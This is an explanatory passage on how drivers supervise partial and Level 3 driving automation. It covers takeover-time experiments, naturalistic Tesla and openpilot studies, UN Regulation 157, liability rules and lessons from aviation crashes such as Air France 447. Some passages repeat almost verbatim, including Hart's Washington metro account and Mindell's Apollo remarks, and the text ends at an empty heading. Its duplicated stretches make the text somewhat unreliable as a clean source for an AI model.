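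A vigilance decrement takes time to build up, so it cannot explain a change that starts straight away. These owners already knew the system and seem to have relaxed as soon as it took over. That looks more like the complacency in Parasuraman's experiments, where people moved their attention to other tasks. It also fits the Volvo trials, in which two of the groups seem to have learned over several weeks how little they had to do while the system was driving. A driver may have both problems, but a coffee break would help only with the vigilance decrement.

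### The evidence that drivers stay watchful

The main evidence on the other side comes from MIT too. Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) recorded Tesla owners and other drivers using Autopilot on real roads. Their paper, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, covers 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off, 8,729 of which involved a "tricky situation", meaning one that could have led to a crash. Several people reviewed each of these situations until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they concluded that every driver had.

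Slashdot's *MIT Study* reports that drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8 per cent of them with Autopilot on. In about nine out of ten tricky situations, the drivers acted before the problem had fully developed. Fridman and colleagues concluded that drivers did not seem to trust the system so much that their supervision suffered significantly.

This can be true even if drivers look away more. The researchers measured what they call "functional vigilance", which includes a driver's ability to judge when and where to let the car drive. Someone might check a message on an empty, straight road and put the phone away before a busy junction. A count of glances away from the road would include that lapse but might not show how well the driver timed it. Critics of partial automation should take this possibility seriously, because inattention matters only if it leads to missed hazards.

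The study is less reassuring about systems that nearly always work. Its drivers covered about 112,500 miles with Autopilot on and met a tricky situation roughly every 13 miles, often enough to remind anyone that the system needs watching. Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have helped to keep drivers alert. Their results therefore describe a system near or above the top of the illustrative table, and cannot show how drivers would behave with one that fails every 10,000 miles.

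The record is also too short to rule out serious danger. If drivers missed a critical failure once every 50,000 miles on average, they would still have about a one in ten chance of driving 112,500 miles without missing one. Because the researchers reviewed occasions when Autopilot was switched off, they could have overlooked hazards that the driver never noticed and that happened not to cause a crash.

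The study's participants may not have been typical drivers. According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the researchers checked the criminal and driving records of short-term participants, who used MIT's cars, and gave them more training than an ordinary buyer gets. They recruited long-term participants, who drove their own Teslas, through flyers, social networks and online forums. These drivers knew about the study and may have wanted Autopilot to look good. The article's writer is an open critic of Fridman, but the researchers themselves acknowledged several of the limits, including the absence of teenage drivers and the possibility that problems would appear only over a longer period.

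In November 2026, Wang and Zhou reported on a much larger collection of takeovers in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They gathered 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers, centred on the moment when a partial system switched off. After they excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights, 6,206 events remained. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they had started before the system switched off, so in most of these takeovers the driver was paying enough attention to act first.

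The risk of a collision often rose after the system switched off, before it fell. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the cars came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five, measured by how long they would have taken to collide at their current speeds. This might be partly because drivers noticed late and partly because a car takes time to slow down.

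Like the MIT researchers, Wang and Zhou could study only the takeovers that happened. Even with 16,446 successful takeovers, we learn little about how many hazards drivers missed, and we need that number to calculate reliability. Many of the drivers in their study were also enthusiasts who had installed openpilot, an add-on system that can drive the car or record its factory system at work.

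## How long does a driver need to take control back?

In experiments, drivers respond on average about 2.7 seconds after a warning or a hazard, but some take more than twenty seconds. A driver who has begun to steer may not yet know what is around the car. How much time drivers have depends on the system. A Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving while the driver gets ready, but a Level 2 system may make a mistake without warning.

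### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is playing a game on a tablet when a motorway system issues a request to intervene. The driver has to notice the signal, look up, work out what the traffic is doing and decide how to respond. They also have to put the tablet down, get their hands and feet to the controls, brake or steer, and then settle the car in its lane at a suitable speed. Some of these steps overlap, since people can reach for the wheel while looking at the road.

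Takeover time runs from the request to take over, or from the event that calls for action, to the driver's first effective response. It does not measure how much the driver had understood by then, and it excludes the time needed to steady the car.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed several of the steps separately. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 on a simulated motorway at 120 km/h. One group played Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. The table shows how long it took for 90 per cent of these players to complete each step, and how far a car travels in that time at 33 metres per second.

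| Step | What the researchers recorded | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | First glance at the road | 3–4 s | 100–133 m |
| Get ready | Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 200–233 m |
| Act | Driver switches the automation off | 7–8 s | 233–267 m |
| Understand the scene | First glances at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s | 400–500 m |

Glances are an imperfect sign of understanding, because someone can look in a mirror and still miss a motorcycle. But it is worrying that some players had probably started driving before they checked what was behind them.

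When something critical happened straight after the request to take over, drivers who had been using the automation braked no later than those who had been driving by hand. Collisions and critical situations were about as common in both groups. Kuehn and colleagues still concluded that the handover must last more than eight seconds for 90 per cent of drivers to react correctly.

### Warnings of five and seven seconds

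Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran one of the most influential experiments, *"Take over!"*, in a BMW simulator. They told 32 company employees that the automation was flawless and gave them a task on a screen. At 120 km/h, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a crash that blocked the road, and a warning tone sounded. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the crash, and half had seven. Another group drove the same route by hand, with no warning tone.

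The researchers left out four of the automation users, who had noticed the crash scene for themselves. The results for the rest were:

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Automation users analysed | 15 | 13 |
| Average time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, automation users | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
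| Average peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration measures how sharply the car braked or swerved. Drivers with less time reacted sooner, but they also braked more often, and a few made unnecessary full stops or swerved on to the hard shoulder. In both automation groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The lane beside them was empty, but on a real motorway there might have been another car in it.

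Many later experiments used warnings of about seven seconds, and Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, suggests that this result helped inspire them. The result is weak support for treating seven seconds as safe, because automation users given seven seconds manoeuvred about three times as violently as the manual drivers. The groups were also small, with only five and eight manual drivers for comparison, and the difference in acceleration between the two automation groups could easily have been due to chance.

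Two seconds is more clearly too short. iMotions, which makes software for behavioural research, describes an experiment in which people watched a video until the automation switched off before a hazard. Few of those who had two seconds to respond got past the hazard safely, while most of those who had five or eight seconds did.

### Taking over without a hurry

Many handovers can be planned. For example, a car can use a map to predict that its driver will have to take over at a motorway exit, and ask well in advance. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) therefore studied drivers who could take back control at their own pace.

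In one study, 26 people sat in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph until a recorded voice asked them to take over. There was no crash ahead, and they had been told to take over only when they felt safe. Their median takeover time was 4.57 seconds when they had no other task and 6.06 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from 2.0 to 25.8 seconds without the magazine, and from 3.2 to 21.0 seconds with it. At 120 km/h, a car would travel about 860 metres during the slowest takeover.

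A driver who took a long time here may have been able to act faster. But the experiment could understate how long people need in ordinary use. The requests to take over or hand back control came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers were expecting them. Someone who has been reading undisturbed for an hour may be slower.

In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared takeover times in the simulator with those in a Tesla on English motorways. Twelve drivers in the Tesla needed a median of 3.08 seconds to take control back, compared with 4.56 seconds for simulator drivers with no other task. The longest takeover on the road lasted 15.41 seconds.

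Comparing the simulator drivers with the Tesla drivers does not show that simulators exaggerate takeover times, because the two groups differed in other ways. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a tablet in the centre of the car, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training for insurance reasons.

Eriksson's thesis reports a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road, but the researchers calculated it after sorting each set of times from shortest to longest. Two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly, so the result shows that the times were spread out similarly, but not that a person who is slow in the simulator will also be slow on the road.

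### Forty seconds to settle down

Drivers may need much longer to recover smooth control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at motorway speeds. On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least ten seconds. Drivers received no advance request to take over in either case.

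Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, then a burst of them. Their steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle. They controlled the car better when the automation switched off at regular intervals, perhaps because they were expecting it.

Merat and colleagues suggested that about 40 seconds might count as the "comfortable transition time" that NHTSA had asked for in 2013. A car travels 1.3 kilometres in that time at 120 km/h. Forty seconds would be a very demanding minimum for a warning, because people can drive adequately before their steering is completely steady. An early request to take over might also let them partly recover while the automation is still in control. But the experiment shows that a driver who has responded within three seconds has not necessarily recovered.

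### Why averages mislead

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72.

The range is wide partly because the experiments set very different tasks. In one experiment, people had to brake as soon as they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time tend to use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A carmaker could therefore get faster takeovers by giving less warning, but this would make the handover more dangerous.

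Within individual studies, holding a device such as a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to the takeover time. A visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds, which suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the device down. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, so experiments that repeat the test may underestimate how long a surprised beginner would take. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

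Even a good estimate of the average takeover time is a poor guide to who will crash. Suppose nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth driver takes 12. With a seven-second warning, the tenth driver hits the obstacle, even though the average is only 3 seconds. If the researchers exclude that driver for failing to respond in time, the average falls to 2 seconds and the results no longer show the crash.

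Zhang and colleagues point out that average takeover times in studies are too low because they leave out people who never reacted. They also found that times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, and they warn against using their data to set a safe warning time. Stanton similarly argues that designers must accommodate "the full range of response times" (*'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*, University of Southampton, 2017).

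At 120 km/h, a car covers about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds. The driver then needs room to act, and even a hard stop on a dry road takes roughly another 70 metres.

### What a Level 3 car must do

UN Regulation 157 sets specific rules for what counts as sufficient notice. In countries that apply it, it covers Level 3 motorway systems, which it calls automated lane keeping systems. When it took effect in January 2021, it limited them to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. The amendment came into force in January 2023, according to the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023).

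The regulation calls the request to intervene a "transition demand". After issuing one, the system must keep driving and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It slows down with its hazard lights on, usually braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve instead of waiting for the driver.

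For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come more than half a kilometre before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

Most takeovers in experiments took less than ten seconds, but some drivers will need longer. Kuehn and colleagues' simulated car also stopped itself if the driver had not taken over after ten seconds, and sometimes it did. The important protection is that the system stays in control until the driver takes over or the car stops, which is the confirmed handover that Inagaki recommended.

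The regulation also requires the car's own displays to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the system issues a request to take over, as the United Nations explains in an earlier amendment. But the car has no control over books, phones and other objects in the driver's hands, which cause some of the longest delays in taking back control.

### Level 3 in late 2026

Few private buyers can now get a Level 3 system. The UN regulation allows these systems to operate at up to 130 km/h, but Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked only up to 95 km/h in Germany and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 only up to 60 km/h. Both makers have since pulled back from Level 3.

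In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for trials on selected roads. Changan's could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing, and Arcfox's at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Fleet operators run these trials, so the approvals did not put the systems on general sale.

Since 2017, German law has let drivers turn their attention away from the road while a Level 3 system is driving. They must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when it should be obvious that the system can no longer be used properly. If there is a crash, the car's keeper is generally liable to the victims, even if the system was driving, and the keeper's insurer pays. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A driver who ignored a signal to take over may also be at fault.

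In Britain, an insurer must pay the victims first when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the user-in-charge loses protection from prosecution if they have not taken over by the end of the period allowed after a request, so takeover time can determine whether they have committed an offence. To help settle disputes, the UN regulation requires cars to record when the system was on and when it issued a request.

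### When a Level 2 system gives no warning

A driver supervising a Level 2 system is not guaranteed ten seconds to take over. If lane centring begins to follow the wrong line at a motorway exit, the time available starts to run out before the driver knows anything is wrong. They have to notice the drift, realise that the car will not correct itself, and then steer. Norman estimates that noticing and understanding an anomaly takes at least ten seconds. That seems too long for an attentive driver who sees a lorry stop ahead, but plausible for a subtle error or a driver who has lost track of the traffic.

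Even drivers who are supposed to be watching react late. In *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?*, Merat and Jamson asked 39 people to keep monitoring the road while a simulated car drove at 40 mph. The vehicle ahead sometimes braked too hard for the automation to handle, for example because another car had pulled out of a side road. The drivers could see each problem developing about three seconds before the brake lights came on.

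When driving by hand, the drivers braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the car ahead. With the automation on, they took 1.9 seconds, by which time their car had travelled another 27 metres. An alarm warned them of a likely collision, and when a car pulled out from the side, 37 of the 39 drivers braked only after hearing the alarm. They may have been waiting for it, or it may have brought their attention back to the road. Either way, they would probably have done worse if the system had failed without sounding the alarm.

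In a 1997 experiment described in Eriksson's thesis, more than a third of drivers did not regain control of the car after its adaptive cruise control failed. The thesis also cites a finding that drivers using both adaptive cruise control and assisted steering took an average of 2.48 seconds to brake after a failure, compared with about one second for sudden braking in manual driving. Google reported a faster average reaction of 0.84 seconds across 272 failures of its self-driving prototypes, but its test drivers were professionals paid to watch for failures.

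A request to take over can make drivers much less likely to crash. In test-track experiments, researchers had a person imitate the automation so that they could control exactly what it did. After a period of very reliable assisted driving, a notable number of drivers hit an object in their path. Fewer crashed when an automated system signaled them to take over before they reached the object.

Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.14 seconds in Level 2 conditions and 2.80 seconds in conditions at Level 3 or above. These averages aren't directly comparable, because people using Level 2 were supposed to be watching the road already, while those at Level 3 were more often doing something else and had more time to respond. The averages also exclude people who didn't respond, so they don't show how often drivers would miss a failure that came without a warning.

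Recordings from real roads are hard to compare with these figures. Many of the drivers Wang and Zhou studied acted before the system switched off, so measuring from the switch-off would give them negative takeover times. To find out how quickly they reacted, researchers would need to know when the hazard first became visible.

Airliners fly in a simpler and more orderly environment than a city street, and after decades of automation they still have pilots. Aircraft designers can also use realistic simulators to find out how people will misunderstand a system before anyone flies with it. Hart argues that simulators are less useful to carmakers because streets vary more than flights do, drivers' abilities differ more than pilots', and some carmakers keep changing the software after selling the car.

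Hart had to look outside aviation for an accident in which the automation had simply broken down. In Washington in 2009, the electronic system that kept metro trains apart briefly failed to detect a train. An alarm sounded in the control centre, but the same alarm went off several hundred times a day and staff largely ignored it. The train behind accelerated automatically, and its operator saw the stopped train and braked too late to avoid a collision. The operator and eight passengers died. Hart infers that engineers have found it easier to make automation reliable than to make it cope with the unexpected or with the habits of the people around it. This is a greater problem for cars, which encounter the unexpected far more often than aircraft or trains do.

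The historian and engineer David Mindell, who is also a pilot, credits people more than machines for aviation's safety. He told MIT News' *Robots and us* that aviation's systems are "all imperfect" and that people are the glue holding them together. Pilots constantly make small corrections and catch both their own mistakes and those of air traffic controllers. On this account, an autopilot is part of a safe system only because somebody skilled is watching it, and a carmaker that copies the autopilot without the crew leaves out the part that is harder to copy.

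Mindell goes further and argues that full automation is the wrong goal. Early planners expected the Apollo spacecraft to fly to the Moon automatically with the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts handled the landings. Mindell says the computer allowed a less automated craft, closer to "the perfect 5" on Sheridan's ten-level scale, where the computer carries out its suggestion once a person approves. A driver could approve a lane change this way, but not every small movement of the wheel.

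Mindell predicted in 2015 that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Driverless taxis have since progressed further than his prediction suggests, but they still rely on remote assistants when they get stuck, so people are still part of the network, as he predicted.

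## Does the comparison with pilots hold?

The comparison with pilots is most useful as a warning. Trained crews sometimes lose track of what their automation is doing, and most of the differences between an airliner and a car make that harder to avoid in a car. These differences also weaken the reassuring claim that automation will do for driving what autopilots did for flying. Whether drivers should be taught the way airlines teach pilots is harder to judge, because nobody has shown how much of the airlines' safety record comes from training.

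### The two jobs side by side

People who compare drivers with pilots usually mean an airline crew. The table compares that crew's working conditions with those of a private driver using partial automation.

| | Airline crew | Private driver |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | Selection by an employer, then classroom and simulator training on the automation | A driving test, and perhaps a short introduction from the dealer |
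| Retesting | Simulator checks, often every six months | Seldom any |
| People on watch | Usually two, with separate duties | One |
| Traffic control | Controllers who keep aircraft apart | Signs, signals and other drivers' judgement |
| Obstacles | Few in the cruise, and a clear runway | Vehicles, people, animals and debris, often metres away |
| Time to respond | Often minutes in the cruise, seconds near the ground | Two or three seconds in many emergencies, sometimes less |
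| Upkeep | Licensed engineers working to a schedule | The owner's responsibility |
| Fatigue rules | Legal limits on working hours | No limit on hours at the wheel |
| Incident reporting | Airlines that share safety lessons | Carmakers that compete on safety |

Booher, who has flown Boeing 737s for more than 15,000 hours and owns a Tesla Model Y, describes his training in *Here's What An Actual Pilot Thinks Of Tesla's Autopilot* (2021). His manuals contain thousands of pages on the aircraft's autopilot, and he had to satisfy an examiner before using it with passengers. In his talk *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), Norman says that many pilots return to a high-quality simulator every six months, while drivers seldom train again after passing their test.

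A second pilot can catch what the first one misses. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward*, point out that the FAA has formally defined the duties of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. They say no such definitions exist for the driver of an automated car, but SAE International's standard does give the driver of a Level 2 car the job of supervising it. However, someone can buy and use the car without hearing of that standard, and no passenger has the job of noticing the driver's lapses.

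AVweb's *Autopilots*, a commentary on a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, argues that carmakers also have the harder engineering problem. An airliner that lands itself follows a radio beam down to a flat, empty runway. A car must handle close traffic, roads that follow many different standards, and unpredictable people, with nobody enforcing the gaps between vehicles. Aircraft can also pass above or below one another.

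An amateur flying a light aircraft alone would be a closer match for a driver than an airline crew. Amateurs also use autopilots, but they have less training and no co-pilot, and their safety record is far worse than the airlines'.

### Air France 447

The difference in response time is probably the most important one in the table. Gottlieb (2018), in *When Robots Take the Wheel*, interviewed Najmedin Meshkati, who teaches aviation safety at the University of Southern California. Meshkati said a pilot may have thousands of feet of altitude and several attempts to recover, while a driver in heavy traffic may have a split second and one chance.

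An accident in 2009 shows how a crew can fail even with the extra time. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May with 228 people on board. A few hours later it was flying on autopilot over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge.

At 2:10:05 a.m. universal time, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The automatic throttle also disconnected, and the crew lost the computer protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

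The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose for a while. But 46 seconds after the disconnection, a stall warning began to sound continuously, and he pulled up again, although the way out of a stall is to push the nose down.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds, the measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

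At 120 km/h, a car would travel almost nine kilometres in that time. In two and a half seconds it travels 83 metres.

However, those figures exaggerate the crew's advantage. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Recovery became harder from then on. Even so, the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning were at least fifteen times the two or three seconds a driver may get.

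The crew also faced a harder problem than most drivers do. They had to work out, at night and from instruments that disagreed, that the aircraft was in a condition they could not see. A driver who looks up and sees a stationary lorry knows at once what is wrong. Norman notes that airline pilots can take minutes to diagnose a fault, and at cruising height they usually have minutes. Drivers need less time than pilots but also have less, and they can still run out of it because looking up and reaching for the controls may take most of their few seconds.

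Inattention reduces the time a driver has to respond, as well as slowing the response. AVweb points out that an attentive driver who sees a lorry about to turn across the road can recognise the threat many seconds before it develops, and slow down. A driver who looks up only when the lorry is across the lane does not have those seconds to react.

Air France 447 is weak evidence about whether crews can take over from automation in an emergency they have practised. AVweb reports that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. Banks and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the crew, the cockpit and the aircraft's systems failed together, and who reject the idea that the pilots alone lost track of events.

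### Pilots near the ground

Pilots sometimes have only seconds to respond. An airliner approaching a runway at 140 knots, on the usual slope of about 3 degrees, descends about 12 feet every second. At 200 feet, it is about 16 seconds from the ground.

The crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 is closer to a driver's situation than Air France 447 is. Christopher Hart, who chaired the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, from 2015 to 2017, describes it in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* The weather was clear and the runway was more than long enough, but the radio beam that guides aircraft down was off for maintenance. The pilot usually left approaches to the autopilot and had lost some of his skill at flying them by hand. He was also new to this type of aircraft and wrongly believed that the automatic throttle was holding his speed. The aircraft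 came in too low and too slow and struck the sea wall in front of the runway, killing three people.

This pilot could see the runway, as a driver can see the road, and lights near it showed whether he was descending at the right angle. He still responded too late. But a crew expects the approach to be demanding and prepares for it, and it lasts only a few minutes. A car on a motorway is always within seconds of something it could hit, and its driver cannot stay as alert for three hours as a crew does during a landing.

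### Does safe flying promise safe driving?

Stanton and Marsden objected to the reassuring version of the comparison, arguing that airlines automate because they need to, whereas drivers are rarely overloaded. The history of the cockpit supports their objection. Banks and colleagues describe how flight management systems, which help pilots plan and follow a route, became standard on Boeing and Airbus airliners by 1984. These systems reduced the work so much that airlines could fly with two people in the cockpit instead of three.

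Carmakers, unlike airlines, also automate to free up time for the person in charge. Among the reasons Banks and colleagues list for automating each kind of vehicle, this one appears only for cars. British drivers spend an average of about 235 hours a year at the wheel, and many would like some of those hours back. Jalopnik's *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes* observes that pilots are employees and drivers are customers. Supervising the automation is part of a pilot's paid work, but drivers buy it partly in the hope of having less to do.

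Even in the cockpit, automation does not always make the job easier. Stanton and Marsden quote an Airbus A320 pilot who loved the aircraft but had "never been so busy in my life".

Hart thinks automation could save many lives on the road, but he does not expect its success in aviation to carry over automatically. Airlines introduced automation in a simpler, more orderly environment than a city street, and decades later they still have pilots. Aircraft designers can also use realistic simulators to find out how people will misunderstand a system before anyone flies with it. Hart argues that simulators are less useful to carmakers because streets vary more than flights, drivers' abilities vary more than pilots', and some carmakers keep changing the software after selling the car.

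Hart had to look outside aviation for an accident in which the automation had simply broken down. In 2009, a Washington metro train briefly disappeared from the electronic system that kept trains apart. An alarm sounded in the control centre, but staff largely ignored it because it went off several hundred times a day. The train behind accelerated automatically, and its operator saw the stopped train and braked too late. The operator and eight passengers died. Hart infers that engineers have found it easier to make automation reliable than to make it cope with the unexpected or with the habits of the people around it. This is a particular problem for cars, which encounter the unexpected far more often than aircraft or trains do.

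David Mindell, a historian, engineer and pilot, credits people more than machines for aviation's safety. He told MIT News' *Robots and us* that aviation's systems are "all imperfect" and that people hold them together. Pilots constantly make small corrections and catch air traffic controllers' mistakes. On this account, an autopilot is part of a safe system only because somebody skilled is watching it, and carmakers will find the autopilot easier to copy than the crew.

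Mindell goes further and argues that full automation is the wrong goal. Early planners expected the Apollo spacecraft to fly to the Moon automatically with the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts handled the landings. Mindell says the computer allowed a less automated craft, closer to "the perfect 5" on Sheridan's ten-level scale, where the computer carries out its suggestion once a person approves. A driver could approve a lane change this way, but not every small movement of the wheel.

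In 2015 Mindell predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Driverless taxis have since come further than his prediction suggests. But people are still involved, as he said they would be, because remote assistants help the taxis when they get stuck.

Booher gives the best case for reassurance. He says that when the car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle in front, he can look for other risks, such as a cement lorry about to merge or a driver two lanes away who is texting. He finds that this makes his driving safer. Some research supports him. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, note several cases in which automated driving improved people's awareness of the traffic. This can happen when drivers have a reason to keep paying attention.

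Booher has had that reason for his whole career. He recommends a routine that several airlines use: say aloud that you are switching the automation on, verify that it has engaged, monitor it, and intervene if it does anything unexpected. He also says that pilots always keep "a sliver of skepticism". His experience suggests that a person with a pilot's habits can use partial automation well, but it is much weaker evidence about buyers who have never had to learn those habits.

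Driving is also safer than its death toll suggests, which makes its safety hard to improve. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that Americans drive about 3.3 million hours for every fatal crash, according to Gottlieb. That equals one person driving day and night for about 375 years. Supervised automation can be part of an extremely safe system, as it is in aviation, but only measurements on the road can show whether a car and its driver together average more hours between fatal crashes.

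### Do pilots' problems carry over to drivers?

Banks and colleagues warn that if pilots still confuse the modes of their automation, despite strict regulation and long experience with it, drivers with no training can expect to do the same. Young and Stanton use Air France 447 to make a similar point, although they accept that training may offset some of the damage automation does to performance.

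Norman reaches the same conclusion in the 2016 paper *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, which he wrote with Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins. Casner and Hutchins had studied cockpits for decades before they turned to cars. The three warn that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security, and Norman calls the legal requirement that drivers be ready to take over "very misguided" because people cannot do what it requires. Booher, by contrast, thinks drivers should be responsible for their automation because pilots are. Both can be right, since a rule can assign blame without making drivers respond faster.

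Pilots' problems with automation suggest that drivers will have them too only where driving makes those problems at least as bad. It probably does for attention, because a driver has no colleague, no examiner and no rule about rest. A driver's busier surroundings may help keep them awake, but they also contain more hazards to miss.

Drivers already rely on alarms and displays, as pilots do. Jalopnik describes studies of reversing cameras by David Kidd of the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body. Drivers who used the cameras looked over their shoulders and in their mirrors less often, and were more likely to hit objects in shadow, which the cameras show poorly. Like the crews who stopped checking for themselves, these drivers had come to use an extra source of information as their main one.

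The comparison is less certain for mode confusion. Some cars switch functions on and off by themselves as the speed changes, which can lead to the same mistakes that pilots make. But a car has fewer modes than an airliner, its driver can usually see through the windscreen when it leaves its lane, and pressing the brake both slows the car and takes back control of its speed. Pilots have no equivalent, because an airliner cannot stop in the air while the crew works out what is wrong.

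The evidence is weakest for loss of skill. De Winter and colleagues found few experiments on whether automation causes it, and described the evidence so far as correlational. A proper test would need one group of people to give up automation for a long time while another kept using it.

Older laboratory work suggests that people retain continuous control skills better than step-by-step procedures. In a 1958 experiment, participants learned to hold a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. When they tried again one to two years later, they did worse for the first fifteen minutes than they had at the end of their practice. Steering is mostly continuous control, so drivers may not lose much of this skill. But a driver who has to avoid a crash immediately after taking over will have no time to warm up.

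Researchers know how often pilots make mistakes partly because pilots report them. Jalopnik cites a 1995 NASA study in which American pilots reported straying from their intended altitude once an hour after the automation did something unexpected. That presumably means once an hour across the country, since the rate would be absurdly high for a single flight. Such errors seldom lead to deaths, so investigators can learn from them without waiting for a fatal crash. Private drivers don't habitually report it when their car does something they didn't expect.

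Writers who use crashes as warnings also sometimes get the facts wrong. Norman and his co-authors wrote that the crew and the automation fought for control of the Airbus that crashed at the Habsheim air show in 1988, and that the automation flew it into the trees. John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB who had also worked for Airbus, told them that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. They published a correction and apologised for repeating a rumour. Banks and colleagues, comparing Airbus with Boeing, use a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, as a Boeing example, but the aircraft was a Bombardier turboprop.

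These errors do not invalidate the warning, which rests on experiments with drivers as well as on stories about aircraft. The warning is strongest for attention and reliance on alarms, plausible for mode confusion, and still largely a guess for skill.

### Did training make flying safe?

In 2019, Casner and Hutchins argued for teaching drivers about automation. They hold that no difference between drivers and pilots justifies leaving drivers untrained. This is fair, because a driver has less time to react than a pilot and no colleague to help, so the driver has more need to know what the system will miss. Casner told Jalopnik that cars that do more for us "require us to know more".

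Drivers need training, but that does not show that training would work. As evidence that it would, Casner and Hutchins rely on their graph of American airline crashes, in which the rate fell while airlines were teaching crews about automation. The timing is consistent with training having reduced crashes, but also with other explanations.

Hart explains the same fall differently. He presents the 80 per cent drop in the fatality rate of American airlines between the mid-1990s and 2017 as an example of what voluntary collaboration can achieve. Airlines do not advertise themselves as the safest, and they freely tell one another what has gone wrong. As Hart puts it, "anybody's accident is everybody's accident". If training and the sharing of lessons grew in the same years, their effects cannot be separated using a single national graph. Each would probably have helped the other, since shared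 reports give instructors something to teach.

Equipment also changed. In the late 1990s, airlines began to fit terrain warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored map, and American regulators required them in the early 2000s. These changes are hard to reconcile with the claim that cockpits and regulations hardly changed while the crash rate was falling.

The argument also assumes that training can take longer than equipment to show its full effect. Airlines developed crew resource management after crashes in 1972 and 1978, long before the rate fell. If training could take that long, so could the collision warnings that became compulsory in 1993, or the autopilots that had reached half the fleet by 1996.

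Comparing airlines that introduced the training in different years would be a better test. If training was the cause, each airline's record should have improved after it introduced the training. Fatal crashes are too rare for this comparison, but smaller errors, such as flying at the wrong height, might be common enough.

Training probably contributed to the fall, but the graph does not show how much. Drivers would also get much weaker training. An airline can make training a condition of the job and ground a pilot who fails. Jalopnik asks whether car buyers would attend even a mandatory one-hour class at the dealership or choose a different car. The airlines' experience justifies running trials with drivers, but it does not reliably predict the results.

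### What aviation might learn from cars

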